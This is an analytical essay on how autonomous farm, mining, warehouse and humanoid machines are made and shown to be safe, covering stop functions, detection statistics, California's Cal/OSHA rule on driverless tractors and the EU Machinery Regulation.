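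The FarmDroid's trip wire is about as simple as a safety function can be. Larger machines often have a safety controller, a separate computer with its own control over the brakes or the power. Many times a second, it checks a short list of conditions, such as whether the machine is inside its boundary, below its speed limit and clear of obstacles. If any check fails, it stops the machine, whatever the learned system has commanded. *Built for the Real World*, by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, describes how a controller of this kind inside the company's humanoid robot, Digit, intervenes if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

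Engineers can calculate how much clear space a machine needs. Suppose a warehouse carrier travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres a second every second. It travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, and stops after 1.3 seconds. In that time, somebody walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, a speed that safety engineers often assume, covers another 2.1 metres. The sensor must therefore detect people at least 3.3 metres away, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

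### What each safeguard misses

Each safeguard covers some failures and leaves others, so builders combine several:

| Safeguard | Failure it covers | Failure it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | The machine fails to detect people or misjudges its path | Somebody is inside when the machine starts |
| Geographic boundary | The machine leaves its route or field | The map is wrong, or a person is inside the boundary |
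| Limit on speed and force | The machine detects someone late or bumps into them | The machine traps a person, or is heavy enough to do harm slowly |
| Independent person detection | The main perception system misses someone | Dust or an obstruction hides the person from both systems |
| Safety-rated stop | The main software crashes or gives a dangerous command | Nothing triggers the stop, or stopping is itself dangerous |
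| Loss-of-signal stop | The machine is out of contact | The signal returns while someone is close by |
| Event recording | The same fault happens again | The first accident, or a miss that no sensor registered |

An exclusion zone is the most powerful of these safeguards, because a machine can't hit people who aren't there, but it protects repair workers least. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old who entered a robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the robots to test the repair. The worker watched two cycles, stepped into one robot's area during the third, and was killed when the arm came down. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker entered a machine to find a fault and closed the interlocked door. This kind of interlock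 detects whether the door is shut, but someone may still be inside. Workers are better protected when each of them puts a padlock on the power switch and keeps the key.

A boundary is only as reliable as the map it is based on, as the autonomous drill that crossed a line of cones in 2018 showed. The state code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia, 2015), lists out-of-date survey plans among the risks and warns about design speeds that ignore operating tolerances. To be safe, a boundary has to lie inside the real edge of the safe ground by at least the machine's stopping distance plus its positioning error.

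A second detector helps more the less often it fails at the same time as the first. If two systems each miss 1% of people, and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if half of each system's misses happen in dust thick enough to blind both, then both fail about once in 200 encounters, 50 times as often. Adding a radar to a camera therefore helps more than adding another camera, because dust affects radar and cameras differently.

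A loss-of-signal stop usually relies on a regular pulse, and the machine stops if no pulse arrives within a set time. The collisions at Christmas Creek and in Queensland happened after the connection returned, so the machine also needs to stay stopped until somebody confirms that the area is clear. That person needs a good view of the area, and the Western Australian code lists remote restarts by someone who lacks a good view as a risk.

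Recording can prevent the next accident if the mine investigates the right events. The code's reporting table helps identify them by treating a machine's failure to stop on command as a reportable incident, even if it hits nothing, but not a failure to start.

### How often may a stop function fail?

Engineers rate a protective function by how often it would fail dangerously. For a stop function, a dangerous failure is one that leaves the machine able to move when it should not. The international standard ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. Level d covers rates from one dangerous failure per ten million hours to just under one per million. The same range is called safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that Digit's safety controller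 provides functions at level d.

If an emergency stop relies on one electrical switch, and such switches fail dangerously once in 50 years (438,000 hours) of continuous use on average, the rate is about 2.3 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level c. The designer can add a second switch, so that either one can cut the power, and a self-test that finds a broken switch before the other is likely to fail. The stop then fails only if both switches do. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, such as a power surge that welds both sets of contacts, the rate falls to about 0.11 per million hours, and the stop can reach level d.

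Nearly all the remaining risk is in that 5%, so ISO 13849 also requires measures against failures with a shared cause and sets rules for the software. The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so a stop that uses a level d controller and a lower-rated sensor isn't rated level d.

This method works for switches because they wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure by testing many of them. A neural network doesn't wear out, but it can miss the same kneeling worker every time, even when its computer is working properly. How often it fails this way depends on how often people kneel in front of it, so the same network's failure rate would vary from farm to farm.

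The tractor in the earlier illustration failed to detect one person in every 20,000 hours at its middle threshold, or 50 in a million hours, which is at least 50 times the rate that level d allows. The comparison is rough, because ISO 13849 counts a failed function whether or not anyone is in danger at that moment. Keeping people away from the tractor can close the gap. In the illustration, somebody entered its path every 200 hours. If a fence and a locked gate reduced that to once in 10,000 hours, the same network would miss one person in a million hours.

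Builders can also avoid safety-rating a neural network by using a function that measures distance without recognising objects. A safety laser scanner stops a carrier when anything comes too close, whether a worker or a cardboard box. This works on a swept warehouse floor, but in standing maize it would stop a tractor continually. To get work done outdoors, a machine has to tell people from plants, which currently requires learned perception.

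Agility has chosen recognition even for indoor work. Its new model, Digit 5, detects people with AI algorithms and several vision-based sensors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, and the detection runs on a computer that Nvidia sells for safety applications. The protective function therefore relies on a judgement that comes without an explanation. A rating for the computer covers broken chips but not misread images. Agility, which is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions, argues that makers should measure where their models fail and keep checking them after delivery, in case performance drifts as conditions change. Both measures are sensible, but neither gives a buyer a failure rate per hour.

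### Mines, farms and factories

The rules for mines depend on the operator knowing who is on site. The Western Australian code advises operators to separate driverless machines from crewed ones where possible, to control entry, and to consider separate roads for light vehicles. Everyone on site should have training in the hazards. The group that wrote the code held a workshop in 2014 with the committee behind ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, to keep the two documents consistent.

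Under the code, an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when communications fail. The code sets no failure rate, leaving each mine to work out the performance levels it needs from a risk assessment. It also does not apply to remote operations centres, where a mistake can send a truck towards somebody in the pit.

Farms can't control entry the way mines can. ISO 18497, first published in 2018 and replaced by a four-part version in 2024, covers autonomous farm machines. One part covers the zones where the machines work, and another covers obstacle detection. The rules therefore allow for people arriving unannounced, and they depend much more than the mining rules do on the machines' ability to detect people and obstacles.

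A draft of the farm standard required machines to detect a barrel-shaped test object. In 2016 Steen and colleagues set out to show that a machine could meet this requirement and still be dangerous. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, they trained a network that detected the barrel very reliably in row crops but ignored people.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, is written for factories with trained employees and a known layout. Its second part covers the whole installation, including fences and sensors. The 2025 revision added limits on contact between robots and people that ISO had previously published separately. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German research institute, quotes three of the thresholds at which a brief collision starts to hurt: 220 newtons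 for the abdomen, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee.

| Setting | Who the rules expect nearby | Main protection | Who is least protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Trained people with permission, mostly in vehicles | Controlled entry and reserved roads | Someone on foot among the trucks |
| Farm | Possibly anyone, including walkers and children | Defined working zones and obstacle detection | Someone the sensors fail to recognise |
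| Factory | Employees who know the robot | Fences, distance or limits on contact | Someone repairing the robot |

A machine approved for one setting can therefore be unsafe in another, even when it works properly. For example, a factory arm whose safety depends on trained workers would be unsafe around untrained customers in a shop.

### Robots that fall over when the power goes

Most of these safeguards end by stopping the machine, so they protect people only if the stopped machine is safe. A two-legged humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, and cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (2026). Walking at one metre a second, it would have about 65 joules of kinetic energy. If it toppled and its centre of gravity dropped 80 centimetres, the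 fall would release about 1,000 joules, although a person underneath would not absorb all of that energy.

Agility's engineers added a safety controller outside an earlier version of the company's Digit robot, and when communication between the two failed, the robot fell over. They then moved the controller on board and gave the robot a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. The company decided that even this could not guarantee people's safety, so it kept its robots behind barriers.

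The Western Australian mining code defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely, "whether the equipment is operating or shut down". Humanoid robots need a definition like that, because their safest position may be a powered crouch. Digit 5, a humanoid, can move aside, wait or sit down, depending on how close someone is. But sitting down takes time and working legs, so it is of little use if a leg motor has failed or the battery has just died.

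The second difficulty is that a humanoid has to pick things up to be useful, whereas warehouse carriers stay safe by avoiding all contact. According to Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade show, "If your safety principle is never touch anything, it makes it very hard". Wise distinguished cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space without handling the same object, from collaborative safety, in which both can hold the same object. Wise said that no humanoid had achieved even cooperative safety at that time.

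Fraunhofer's researchers measured the force of collisions with the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that weighs 35 kilograms and stands 1.32 metres tall. The robot had no certified safety functions. A downward blow from its hand produced about 190 newtons at normal speed and about 500 when the movement took half the time. When the whole robot walked into the measuring device at about one metre a second, the force reached 530 newtons, well above all three pain thresholds quoted earlier. Exceeding a pain threshold does not necessarily mean injury, and the researchers expect lighter collisions with the G1 to do only temporary harm, but they expect larger humanoids to be capable of lasting harm.

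### A standard that is still a draft

No published standard was written for humanoid robots. According to Fraunhofer's guide, ISO 10218 does not cover them, and the standard for service robots covers them only outside industry, where it requires a robot to be stable in all circumstances. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* criticizes existing standards more generally for suiting static, isolated machines. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that the rules lag behind the technology.

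ISO 25785-1 should fill part of the gap. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to keep their balance. ISO listed it as a committee draft in mid-2026, and it was still under committee review in September. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Novanta, a supplier in the working group, explains in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them.

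The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part will cover how each workplace installs and uses the robot. Deployment is moving faster than the standard. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the Chinese government wants those standards by 2028, and that in June it launched an initiative to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026.

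Agility's current robots work inside enclosures at nine customers' sites and have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Those hours are good evidence that the robots can do the work, but poor evidence of how safely they would work around people, because the enclosures kept people away. An independent laboratory also passed Agility's Digit robot in a field inspection, but Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* acknowledges that such inspections are specific to one site. Early customers are due to get Digit 5, the first model intended to work without barriers, in the first half of 2027.

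Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in November 2025, claiming that it dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint alleges that impact tests on one model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

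Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. Press reports give the depth as either a quarter or three-quarters of an inch. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The force figure is plausible for a strong robot and would not by itself make it unfit for work, since a forklift can also break a skull. The more serious allegation is that executives gutted the safety plan after showing it to investors.

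### Does a safe machine have to work alone?

Critics object that these safeguards make a machine safe by making it useless. A robot kept away from people can't help a nurse lift a patient or hand a part to a mechanic. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If those are feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. That arithmetic is sound even though Agility, which lost $140 million on $1.8 million of revenue in 2025, has a strong interest in removing the enclosures.

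The objection to exclusion zones is weak for much of the work that autonomous machines do now. Nobody needs to stand in a field while a tractor discs it, and a haul road is safer without pedestrians. Warehouse robots have moved shelves on closed floors for years. An exclusion zone in these places requires some fencing and discipline, but the machine loses very little output.

Where people and machines share a floor, a machine can often slow down instead of stopping. At 0.5 metres a second, the carrier described earlier needs 1.2 metres of clear space instead of 3.3, so it can keep moving past people in an aisle. If people are nearby for half of a shift, a carrier that slows to a third of its speed around them covers 67% of the distance it would cover in an empty building, compared with 50% for one that stops each time.

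Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a factory arm that applies the same principle without a fence. It can move at up to 10 metres a second, and it adjusts its speed when its sensors detect something moving nearby. An independent company has certified its safety functions at level d. This is good evidence that a fast robot does not always need a fence, although the arm stays in one place, reaches only 90 centimetres, lifts five kilograms and does not have to balance. Bloomberg's report on Digit 5 notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels, so a buyer with a flat floor needs a specific reason to choose legs.

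The objection is strongest when a person and a robot have to handle the same object, because they can't be kept apart and the only safeguard left is a limit on the robot's force. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kilograms. Holding up a box of that weight takes about 223 newtons, slightly more than the threshold at which a blow to the abdomen starts to hurt. A fixed limit low enough to prevent pain would therefore leave the robot too weak for the job. The limit has to change depending on what the robot is touching, so the robot has to tell a box from a person.

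## How can a machine be shown to be safe before it is allowed to work alone?

Engineers can rate an emergency stop from the known failure rate of its switches, but they have no such figure for a neural network that has to tell a person from a box or a maize plant. They have to test the network in trials or let it work and count what goes wrong, and both take longer when the harm is rarer.

### Thirty million hours without a death

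Suppose a fleet of autonomous tractors has worked for n hours without killing anyone. If the death rate is r per hour, the chance of seeing no deaths in that time is about e<sup>−rn</sup>. That chance is about 5% when r equals 3/n, and lower at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the upper bound on the death rate, with 95% confidence.

To show that the tractors kill fewer than one person in 10 million hours, the owner needs 30 million hours without a death. A thousand tractors, each working 1,000 hours a year, would take 30 years to reach that total. The target isn't especially strict. American farming, forestry and fishing had 20.9 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, or about one in 9.6 million hours if each worked 2,000 hours that year. That rate includes deaths unrelated to tractors.

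A good machine can also fail this test through bad luck. If the tractors' true rate were one death per 20 million hours, half the permitted rate, they would still have a 78% chance of causing at least one death in 30 million hours. After one death, they would need about 47 million hours in total to prove the same thing.

### What near misses can show sooner

Failures to detect somebody are far more common than deaths, and a simple product links the two:

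deaths per hour = encounters with people per hour × share of people missed × share of misses that kill

In the earlier illustration, a person entered the tractor's path every 200 hours and the tractor failed to detect 1% of them, which makes one miss every 20,000 hours. If one miss in 500 were fatal, the tractors would kill one person every 10 million hours. A fleet of a thousand would then have about one death every ten years but 50 misses every year. If better cameras cut the misses to 25 the next year, the owner could be fairly sure that the improvement was real.

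The weak point is the figure of one in 500. To confirm it, the owner would need 1,500 misses without a death, which at 50 a year would again take 30 years. The figure can also change without anybody noticing. An update might halve the number of misses by recognising more people who are standing up, most of whom would have stepped aside anyway. Kneeling workers would be no safer, and a larger share of the remaining misses would be fatal.

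The tractor's log may not record a miss, so an accurate count of misses also needs a second source, such as a separate camera whose footage people review afterwards.

Test crews can get part of the answer faster by using dummies. If a tractor detects a dummy 300 times out of 300, its miss rate for that test is below 1%, with 95% confidence. A crew can arrange 300 encounters in a few days, whereas ordinary work would take 60,000 hours to produce that many. But the result holds only for the postures, light and crops that the crew tried. Steen and colleagues trained a network to detect a standard barrel while ignoring people, and it would have passed any test that used only barrels.

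### When an old record stops counting

Each hour in a safety record was worked by a particular version of the software. If a maker updates a thousand tractors twice a year, each version works about 500,000 hours before the next one replaces it. Half a year without a death shows only that the version kills fewer than one person in about 167,000 hours, a limit 60 times the target rate. The maker can combine the records of several versions, but only if it assumes that no update made the machine less safe.

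Before releasing each new version, a sensible maker runs it on saved recordings, including those of every known miss. This catches old faults that have come back, but it can't show how the new version handles a scene that nobody has recorded.

New conditions weaken a record in a similar way. If a fleet has a million clean hours but only 1% of them were at dusk, its 10,000 dusk hours can only rule out a death rate above one in about 3,300 hours at dusk. That very weak limit is the relevant one for a farm where pickers walk home across the field at that time.

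### A comparison that farms can't make

Driverless taxis have the kind of record that farm machines lack. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable, but chance is not a plausible explanation for so large a gap over that distance.

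Even 270 million miles is a short distance for comparing deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three over that distance. Injury crashes are a better measure because there are enough of them to compare. Waymo also has trouble with new conditions. In the same month as the Fortune report, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

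Nobody has the figures to do the same analysis for tractors. Police record injury crashes on public roads, and researchers can estimate how far people drive. Farm accident reports generally don't distinguish driverless machines from ordinary ones, according to Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service. Figures for hours worked are also hard to find. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County in California, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that her office keeps no inventory of the autonomous machines working there and hears about new ones from growers, public announcements and field days.

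Farm machines also differ from each other much more than taxis do, so a milking robot's clean safety record would be no evidence that a self-driving grain cart is safe.

### California's rule and the two petitions

California has argued about this shortage of data for eight years. A workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The operator may stand elsewhere on the machine if it moves at no more than 2 mph and the controls are within ten feet and easy to reach. The rule was meant to prevent overturns and to stop drivers jumping off moving machines. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the rule, but only a separate Standards Board, with seven members appointed by the governor, can change it.

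In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked the Cal/OSHA Standards Board to let an operator work without being on the machine, as long as the farm followed the manufacturer's instructions. Cal/OSHA visited two sites that used such technology and found very little data to establish a safety record. The board refused the request in May 2019 (*Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, 2019).

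Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, tried again in December 2021 with a more detailed plan. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* describes the plan. The technology would first work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then work another 500 hours, over all four seasons, with the operator off the tractor but still on site and alerted whenever it detected an obstacle. It could advance from each stage only after no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents. The tractor would also have to stop before anyone came within seven feet.

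A thousand hours without a close call would be a weak test. At the rate in the earlier illustration, five people would enter the tractor's path in that time. A tractor that missed 5% of people would have a 77% chance of detecting all five, so it would probably pass. The test also gives a company a reason not to record close calls, since reporting one would delay approval of its own machine.

Cal/OSHA concluded that there was too little data to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board's staff were more sympathetic to the petition and recommended an advisory committee. In June 2022 the board rejected the petition by four votes to three, according to *FWEDA* (2022), a statement by an equipment dealers' association. Some members objected that farmworkers' unions and advocates had no part in a trial Monarch was already running, Agri-Pulse reported.

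That trial depended on a temporary experimental variance, which let one employer depart from the rule while collecting data. The board told its staff to follow the trial's progress. This made one company's tractors the state's main source of evidence, although the trial was too small to establish a death rate.

### From empty fields to a stalled committee

The board repeatedly refused farm groups' requests for a committee. At one hearing, its members criticised manufacturers for having no worker safety data specific to California's farms. They also passed on labour's questions about what would happen if a tractor lost its connection and crushed somebody, a hacker took control, or eight tractors stopped at once, Agri-Pulse reported. These questions are reasonable, and the mines' experience with lost connections shows that the first risk is real.

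The position changed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom installed a new chair, Joseph Alioto, in June, and in August Cal/OSHA issued a memo allowing driverless machines where no workers are in the zone of danger, which in practice means empty fields. ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, had already reported around the time of the first petition that Cal/OSHA applied the rule only when workers were in the field with the machine.

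In November 2024 the board finally ordered a committee, and told it to plan how to collect data. Makers, growers, unions, farmworkers' advocates, regulators and university engineers met three times in 2025, ending with a demonstration in Salinas. The committee could find hardly any reliable injury figures for driverless tractors, either in the state or in other countries, Agri-Pulse reports. The staff then offered four options:

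1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields where people are working.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the state's rules for self-driving cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each autonomous machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule, and rely on variances.

On 19 November 2025 Monarch filed notices that it was laying off 97 workers at two addresses in Livermore, effective the same day. The next day the board discussed the options. According to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025), the board declined to vote and told the committee to find a faster solution. Agri-Pulse gives a milder account, in which Alioto described the report as purely informational and promised no decision soon.

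The Mendocino Voice found no item on autonomous equipment in the agendas that the board posted from January to August 2026, and the document containing the staff's options was not public. Growers and manufacturers had meanwhile taken their case to the governor's office and the legislature. Farm employers and legislative leaders agreed on a compromise that would have allowed autonomous farm machines throughout the state and required reports on their use, any injuries or incidents, and any workers they displaced, but the legislature left it out of the employment bill it passed on 31 August. In *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026), the California Farm Bureau, which represents growers, blames labour opposition for the omission.

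The latest step is a stakeholder meeting that the Cal/OSHA Standards Board scheduled for 1 December 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists the meeting as the first on the subject, so the board appears to be starting again. The notice lists the code sections under discussion as "TBD".

### What each side wants

Growers argue that the ban keeps people in dangerous jobs. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, told the board that his staff love the autonomous equipment, and that workers don't have to wear protective suits when machines spray on their own. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the situation absurd because the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already run without a rider.

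The argument about dangerous jobs is strongest for the driver, and the 2024 memo already lets growers take the driver off a tractor in an empty field. GUSS sprayers work this way in California's orchards. The remaining dispute is over fields with workers in them, where removing the driver protects the driver but may endanger the rest of the crew. Little's comparison with parks exposes an inconsistency, but it isn't evidence that the machines are safe in either place.

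Makers are mostly worried about time. AEM estimates that the path modelled on self-driving cars could take close to a decade. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, told the board that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers added that makers update these systems every few years, and that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. A slow approval could apply to a machine no longer sold. Frequent updates are a good reason to avoid a single lengthy approval, but they also mean that regulators need new evidence after each major update.

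Miiller also pointed out that makers already design to international standards. But the board's staff noted about both petitions that the 2018 standard for autonomous farm machines contained general principles and no specific benchmarks. A maker could therefore follow it without learning how often its tractor failed to detect a person.

Rob Carrion, who represents a union of operating engineers, wants more information on incidents and near misses before the board decides. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, a trade newsletter, describes labour's opposition as "ostensibly" about safety, implying that unions really want to protect jobs. Unions may well want both, but their motives don't affect whether the data exist, and Cal/OSHA has agreed with them since 2019 that the data are lacking.

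John Shutske, a safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, favours several layers of protection. Makers would follow strong design standards, machines would record near misses in a black box, and workers would know where the boundaries were. Models meant to operate near people would also have to pass a final performance test. This demands more than growers want, but only the performance test could delay a new model.

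### How real is the deadlock?

Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California's farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law." A tractor can establish a safety record there only by working among people without a driver, which the rule forbids until such a record exists.

He is right about the most important evidence but overstates the general point. The rule appears to let a tractor drive itself among workers as long as an operator sits at the controls. Engineers could then count how many people it detected and how often the operator stepped in. They can also test the tractor with dummies in empty fields, and a company can apply for a variance from the rule. Only Monarch had been through that process by late 2025, although Agtonomy, a Californian company that automates tractors, had applied.

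None of this would show how a crew behaves around a driverless tractor. Workers may keep further away from it, or may come to rely on it to stop, as some drivers in mines seem to have done. Permission to work in empty fields won't provide that evidence either. A tractor can't fail to detect people who aren't there, so even a million hours without an incident would be almost worthless as evidence about its safety in a crowded vineyard.

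Unions also have good reason to be wary of records from elsewhere. California grows many crops that crews tend and pick by hand, so a machine there may encounter more people in a morning than a tractor in an Indiana maize field does in a season. The number of encounters with people matters more than how many hours a machine has run or in which state.

### Four ways to get the evidence

| Approach | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
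|---|---|---|
| Release by weight and speed | Light, slow machines rarely do serious harm | How much harm a heavy machine's misses would do |
| Trials with observers | The share of workers that one model misses | Rare conditions, and how people behave with no observer there |
| Compulsory near-miss reports | Which faults recur, and whether they are becoming rarer | Misses that nobody noticed, and the death rate |
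| Data from other states | Whether the machine works reliably over many hours | How it performs among Californian field crews |

Limiting a machine's weight and speed reduces the harm it does when it fails to detect someone. The driverless Thorvald robots that Bonterra Organic Estates is trying out near Hopland weigh about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a sprayer. Such a robot has a tenth of the tractor's kinetic energy at the same speed, and a ninetieth at a third of the tractor's speed. Regulators can therefore let light machines work among people with much weaker evidence that they detect people reliably. The light machine's detection record is also useful evidence if a heavier machine later uses the same cameras and software, although a camera mounted higher up may not see a crouching worker in the same way.

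Weight is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small robot with a mower blade can do severe harm at walking pace. A limit can also be too low to be useful. According to Cal-OSHA Reporter, commercial machines run at 8 to 12 mph, and farms in other states use equipment that far exceeds the limits under discussion in California.

Trials with observers would produce the missing figure fastest. Suppose a vineyard robot working alongside a crew passes somebody 20 times a day. Ten such robots would have 3,000 encounters in 15 working days, and if they detected the person every time, the rate of missed detections would be below 0.1%. This is far more practical than waiting for 30 million hours, but it assumes that the encounters are independent. Three thousand encounters with the same dozen people, all in bright vests and good light, would be much weaker evidence. A trial should therefore vary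 the crews, crops and seasons, and keep the results for each condition separate.

An observer can't always stop a machine in time, so these trials would expose workers to some risk. The trials should start at low speed, after tests with dummies. The workers would also need a real chance to refuse and a say in the design, which would answer the board members' complaint about Monarch's trial.

Near-miss reporting would be cheap, and it is the only one of the four approaches that keeps producing evidence after each update. The reports must include hours worked and encounters with people, or the most widely used machine will look like the most dangerous. Makers who report honestly will look worse than those who don't, as the mines' records suggest, so a regulator should punish makers for failing to report near misses, not for having them. The compromise the legislature dropped would have been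 a start, since it required reports on use as well as incidents.

For road vehicles, California accepts data that makers have already logged in other states. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released in April 2026, a self-driving heavy truck must complete 500,000 test miles before commercial use, but only 100,000 have to be in California, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. The maker tests first with a safety driver and then without one before moving to commercial use, and must present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

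The mileage alone proves little about deaths. Half a million miles without a death would rule out only rates above about one per 167,000 miles, which is hundreds of times the average on American roads. The requirement still gives engineers time to find common faults, and it is a compromise between local and outside evidence. A similar rule for farm machines could accept dummy tests and reliability data from anywhere, but require a fixed number of encounters with working crews in California.

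Copying the DMV's stages might not satisfy the unions. The Teamsters, who also sat on the farm committee, are suing the DMV over its new rules. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported the lawsuit in August, when Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive permission to test heavy trucks.

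## What does the law demand, and who answers when someone is hurt?

California's farm rule requires an operator at the controls. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines that have no operator. From 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, makers must meet its requirements before they sell a machine in the EU.

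### The means to watch, but nobody watching

Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine is one that keeps its essential safety functions working "without permanent interaction of an operator". Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function, which is a remote link that sends a supervisor information and alerts and accepts a few orders. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine's control system must still carry out the safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

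The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The regulation defines the surveillance as "non permanent", so it requires the means to watch the machine and, in practice, somebody to receive the alerts, but not a person who watches all the time. A farmer who answers alerts on a phone while doing other work could comply, as long as the phone gives a complete and accurate view of the machine and the area around it. National governments can still make their own rules to protect people while the machines are in use, so a country could probably require on-site supervision.

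Relying on alerts is reasonable because people are bad at watching reliable machines, and the regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The required alerts can't help someone the machine has failed to detect. That person's protection depends on a separate requirement, under which the machine must work inside a zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate.

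The law is stricter about restarts. A supervisor may restart a machine remotely only if its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or on camera. Losing or regaining a network connection must not create a hazard. The trucks at Christmas Creek and in Queensland, which hit other machines after their signal returned, would not have met that requirement.

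### What the machine must explain and record

The regulation requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to tell its operators, where relevant, what it is going to do "and why", in a way they can understand. A field robot could meet part of this requirement by displaying "stopping: object eight metres ahead", but it could not show why its network classified the object as a person rather than a plant. The regulation permits this unexplained judgement because, when the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the maker only has to come as close as it can.

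Under the regulation, the machine must log interventions in its safety software and each new version, and the log must cover the five years after the upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. The regulation gives an injured worker no right to see either set of records, which exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies, when the authority gives reasons for asking.

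### Who checks a safety function that learns?

Makers of most machines assess their own products and then attach the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess a few categories, including systems that protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The body can examine a sample of the product, approve the maker's whole quality system or check each machine.

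The regulation does not define "self-evolving," and the definition affects who must approve a machine's safety functions. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in the field, the maker of a robot whose network changes only through company updates, as Deere's appears to from published accounts, could approve its own person detection. If it covers any safety function developed through training, an outsider has to review it.

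Several industry associations asked for the outside assessment to start at least 24 months after the official guide to the regulation has settled which products need one, according to ETUC, the European trade union confederation. ETUC opposes any delay. The makers have a point, since they can't easily plan for an assessment until they know whether their products need it. But during those two years or more, people would work beside machines whose learned safety functions only the maker had checked.

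The regulation also excludes most tractors, though not the machinery mounted on them. A separate EU regulation from 2013 covers tractors, which it defines as vehicles designed to reach at least 6 km/h. The Robotti has a top speed of 5 km/h, so it counts as a machine under the first regulation. A driverless version of an ordinary tractor probably falls under the tractor rules, which lawmakers wrote with a driver in mind. The heaviest machines on a farm may therefore not have to meet the new requirements for autonomous machines.

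### Does the AI Act's oversight duty reach work machines?

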